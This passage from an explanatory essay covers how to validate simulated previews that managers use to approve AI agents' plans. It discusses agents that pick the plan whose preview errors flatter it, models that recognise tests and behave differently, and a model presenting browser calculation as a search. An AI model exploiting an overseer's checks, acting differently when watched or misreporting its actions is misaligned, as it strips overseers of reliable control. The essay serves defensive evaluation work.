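Simulated tools become more accurate when they draw on recordings of the real ones. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained a model to imitate more than 7,000 real online services. Agents performed about as well with this model as with the real services, but considerably worse when GPT-4o simulated the services. *Firefly* (2026) replays recorded replies wherever it can, and 78.9 per cent of the replies that reached the agent were byte-for-byte identical to real ones. If an agent makes a call unlike any in the recordings, the simulator returns an error instead of inventing an answer.

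In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested a similar approach on harder material, about 120,000 sessions in which the company's employees had worked with a coding agent. They replayed the final part of each session with a language model simulating the tools, then asked another model which of the two versions was real. At first it chose the simulated version only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the program code from that moment, a library of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to live services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

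A simulation can be mistaken for the real thing and still predict the wrong result. Williams and colleagues also predicted how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in 20 ways in ordinary chats. Most of their predictions across three models were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction, for using the web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. They attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

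Previews also make plans look better than they are when the simulated tools are more reliable than the real ones. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added realistic faults to tests of 21 models. Temporary failures, such as a service that timed out on the first call, reduced accuracy by roughly 30 per cent, and misleading information about the tools reduced it by roughly 40 per cent. Spelling mistakes and rewording reduced it by less than 5 per cent. Most of the models were small, so the best current agents may recover better. Even so, a preview in which every service responds immediately provides little evidence of how a plan will perform when one does not.

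Simulated people are also too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same airline and shop customers, in 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were politer, gave more information at the start and complained less when the agent made a mistake. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user with records of five AI researchers at work. In cases where a researcher had corrected an AI agent, the simulation identified the researcher's exact preference about 67 per cent of the time.

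A digital twin is a simulation that imitates one particular installation, such as a company's network or a building. Zhan and colleagues ran a comparable experiment in a real home, where a camera watched lights that a computer switched on and off. The simulator predicted success in all 240 trials. The camera showed 42 failures, in which a light had not yet responded when the system checked it a fraction of a second after the command. Once the lights had settled, there were no failures. The simulator's accuracy therefore depended on when the system checked the lights. A database can behave the same way if it reports that a change is complete before all its copies have been updated.

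The researchers then compared a second simulator with the stored results. It agreed with the first on every trial that both could judge, so it missed the same errors and added no independent check. At two other sites, where the software waited for each device to confirm a change before reporting it, 200 trials produced no false clearances in either the software's reports or the settled results. The results differed because of how the devices reported their state, which the simulators did not model.

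### Grading the database preview

These results are a reason not to give a preview a single grade. A preview might copy a database perfectly but fail to predict how customers will react. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation on a smaller scale, scoring a model's predictions of whether an action will work separately from its predictions of what the action will reveal.

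The four grades in Europe's new simulator certificates adapt easily to previews.

| Grade | What the company must show | What the approver may skip for that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Specific (S) | The feature is an exact copy of this system, or matches logged runs on it | The manual check |
| Representative (R) | The feature matches logged runs on a similar system | Most of the manual check, leaving a spot check |
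| Generic (G) | The feature behaves plausibly, but nobody has compared it with logs | Nothing |
| None (N) | Nothing, because the preview leaves the feature out | Nothing |

A generic preview is still useful for rejecting a plan. If it shows the plan deleting records it should keep, the manager can send the plan back without knowing how accurate the preview is, because a false alarm does little harm. Fidelity matters when the manager wants to use the preview to approve a plan.

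The company grades six features of its preview and matches each with the manual check that it might replace.

| Feature | How the preview simulates it | Grade | Manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Restores last night's backup of the whole database | S | Try the commands on a sample of real records |
| Tool responses | Runs the commands in the same version of the database software | S | Read the commands line by line |
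| Permissions | Uses the standard access rules, without changes that administrators made by hand | R | Review what the agent can read, change and delete |
| Timing | Runs on a smaller machine with no visitors | G | Watch the load while the plan runs |
| Outside services | Replays replies from the payment and email providers' test systems | R | Make test calls to each provider |
| People's reactions | Has a language model play the customers | G | Try the change on a few customers |

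The manager then sets a minimum grade for each feature at each step of the plan, with higher minimums for steps that are hard to undo. As in the European matching rule, a step gets no credit unless every feature reaches its minimum.

| Feature | Copy the records | Switch the website | Email customers | Delete the old database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | S | S | R | S |
| Tool responses | S | S | R | S |
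| Permissions | R | R | R | S |
| Timing | G | R | N | G |
| Outside services | N | R | R | S |
| People's reactions | N | G | R | N |
| Result | Earns credit | Fails on timing | Fails on people's reactions | Fails on permissions and outside services |

The manager can give the preview credit for the step that copies the records. The manager can then skip the sample trial and the line-by-line reading, and only spot-check the permissions, while still having someone watch the load. A mistake in this step would waste only a night's work, because the old database stays unchanged.

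The other three steps earn no credit, but the manager can change them so that they depend less on the weak features. The company can switch 1 per cent of the website's visitors to the new database first and measure how it performs. It can send the email to 200 customers and read their replies. It can also block access to the old database for 35 days before deleting it, which is long enough for any forgotten monthly billing program to fail visibly while engineers can still restore access.

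Each grade applies only within the preview's validated envelope, which is the range of operations the logs cover. If the new website sends the payment provider a kind of request that nobody has recorded, the grade for outside services drops to "none" for that request. The simulator should then stop and report the gap, as *Firefly* does, and the manager withholds credit until engineers have recorded a real reply.

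### Counting false clearances

Before the company trusts these grades, it has to test the preview against plans it has already carried out. *MCP-Persona* (2026) shows how to make the comparison fair. Its developers took 50 records of real use of a workplace app, half successful and half failed. For each one, they worked out the app's exact state before the recorded use began and loaded that state into their simulated version. Any difference in the result had to come from the simulated tools, not the starting data.

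The company can do the same with its backups and logs. An engineer restores the state from before each logged operation, runs the preview without knowing what happened, and compares the preview's prediction with the log. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that evidence about a model's predictions can locate a defect without showing how that defect affects decisions. The company therefore needs to count how often the preview would have led the manager to approve a harmful plan, as well as how often its predictions were correct.

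If the preview shows no serious harm in 300 representative trials and the logs show none either, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the false-clearance rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no false clearances is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.99 per cent. A single false clearance in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 trials without a false clearance.

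This calculation treats the trials as independent. Three hundred copies of similar tables on one server are much weaker evidence than 300 operations on different systems, because one unusual feature of that server could affect them all. The company should also keep separate counts for copying, switching and deleting. In the experiment with the lights, an average over all the checks would have hidden that every failure the camera recorded came from checking too early.

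A preview may also have a clean record only because harmful plans are rare. If one plan in 500 would cause serious harm, a preview that approved everything would still have a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a false clearance. The company should therefore also test the preview on plans it knows to be harmful. If the preview detects all 60 harmful plans in a test, its miss rate is probably below 5 per cent. If 2 per cent of the agent's proposals are harmful and the preview misses 5 per cent of them, the manager would face about one false clearance per 1,000 proposals.

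Logs contain too few harmful plans for this test, because people usually reject the worst ones before anyone runs them. Engineers can add examples by running bad plans, including some with subtle faults, on an isolated copy of the system. One such fault is a copying step that silently shortens long names.

### When the planner chooses the plan that previews best

All these rates are for plans that nobody used the preview to select. An AI agent can generate a hundred plans, preview them all and submit the one with the best result. If each preview has an independent 1 per cent chance of hiding serious harm, the chance that at least one of the hundred does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

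| Plans previewed | Chance that at least one has a flattering error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The danger to the company depends on how flattered plans rank. If the hidden harm has no effect on a plan's ranking, the chosen plan still has only a 1 per cent chance of being flattered. If a flattered plan always ranks first, the chance is 63 per cent. For a database migration, the chance could easily be towards the upper end of that range. A plan that skips the comparison of old and new records is faster and cheaper than one that includes it, so it will tend to look best if the preview fails to show the damage.

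Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, a name that *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006). The highest of many imperfect estimates tends to be one whose error is favourable. *SAFER* (2026), which applies the idea to self-driving cars, shows that the loss from choosing badly depends on the simulator's errors for only two plans, the chosen one and the one that is actually best. So a simulator that is accurate on average can still lead the planner to a bad choice. Searching harder does not help, because it finds the plan the simulator rates highest without correcting the simulator's errors.

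*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) measured the effect in a game with several players. An agent proposed moves, a language model predicted the result of each, and the agent chose the best. When the model did not know what the other players would do, the predicted benefit grew as the agent considered more moves, but the real benefit did not. The researchers also had an agent play whole games inside the language model, then replayed its orders in the real game. Those plans succeeded far less often than plans the agent had made in the real game.

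To deal with this, the company can measure the false-clearance rate on chosen plans, using the same agent and number of candidates it will use in practice. It can limit the number of previews, or at least have the software show the manager how many plans the agent tried. It can also keep a second preview that the agent never sees and run only the chosen plan through it. If the second preview also made errors 1 per cent of the time, independently of the first, the risk would fall from at most 63 per cent to at most 0.6 per cent. But the two smart-home simulators had the same blind spots, and a second preview that shared the first's blind spots would remove almost none of the risk. A second preview that runs real software on an exact copy is more likely to catch the errors of a first preview that relies on a language model.

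Revisions count as part of the search. If a plan fails the preview and the agent keeps adjusting it until it passes, the agent has tried many plans, even though the manager sees only one.

### How well the comparison with aviation holds

A flight simulator represents an aircraft that changes slowly, and the operator usually hears about changes from the manufacturer. A company's software may change several times a day without anyone announcing it. *AIvilization v0* (2026), which simulates a society of AI agents, checks each plan against the state of the world when the agent makes it. Because that state keeps changing, some plans inevitably fail when the agents carry them out. Credit for a plan preview should therefore expire quickly. Just before a database migration starts, software can compare the live database's structure, permissions and program versions with those in the preview, and cancel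 the approval if they differ. It cannot check a payment provider's internal systems this way.

A planner that previews thousands of plans will also systematically find errors in the preview that make bad plans look good, even if nobody designed it to. Pilots don't search a flight simulator for such errors, and aviation's procedure has no rule for this, so the limits on how a planner selects plans have to come from outside that procedure.

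An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it recognised 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from standard tests and mistook 5.38 per cent of real conversations for tests. Simulated conversations that continued real ones were much harder for it to recognise than the standard tests. This is encouraging for previews that start from a copy of the real system, though models may later learn to tell the difference.

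The problem is smaller if the manager approves an exact list of commands, because the commands do the same thing whether or not the agent recognises a preview. An engineer should still check for any that detect which machine they are running on. If the plan lets the agent make decisions along the way, the preview shows only what it decided that time. The manager could then require the agent to stop and ask for new approval whenever it departs from the previewed steps.

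Some harms are also too rare to appear in any practical number of trials. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. Aviation has the same difficulty with rare emergencies, but engineers can often use physical laws to calculate what an aircraft will do. There are no comparable laws for predicting how an AI agent will respond to a strange request.

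In other respects, plan previews are easier to validate than flight simulators. A simulator has to model the atmosphere, but a preview can run the same version of the software on a copy of the database, so that part of the plan needs no prediction. Many plans also consist mostly of familiar operations. A company may never have carried out a particular migration, but it has probably copied tables, changed permissions and restarted servers thousands of times, and it can get credit for those steps separately. It should still test the steps together, because steps that are harmless on their own can do damage in the wrong order.

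Software also produces validation data much faster than aircraft do. A manufacturer seldom repeats a dangerous test flight, whereas every plan the company carries out gives it another result to compare with a preview. At 40 plans a month, it would have 300 comparisons in less than eight months. After a false clearance, engineers can trace the error to a feature, lower that feature's grade and withdraw credit from every step that depends on it.

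Some harm takes months to appear, however, so a result that looks clean the next morning should not count until the company has had time to discover missing records or wrong bills. The count should also restart when the company switches to a more capable agent, even if the simulator stays the same, because a better planner may find simulator errors that the old one never reached and that make a plan look better than it is.
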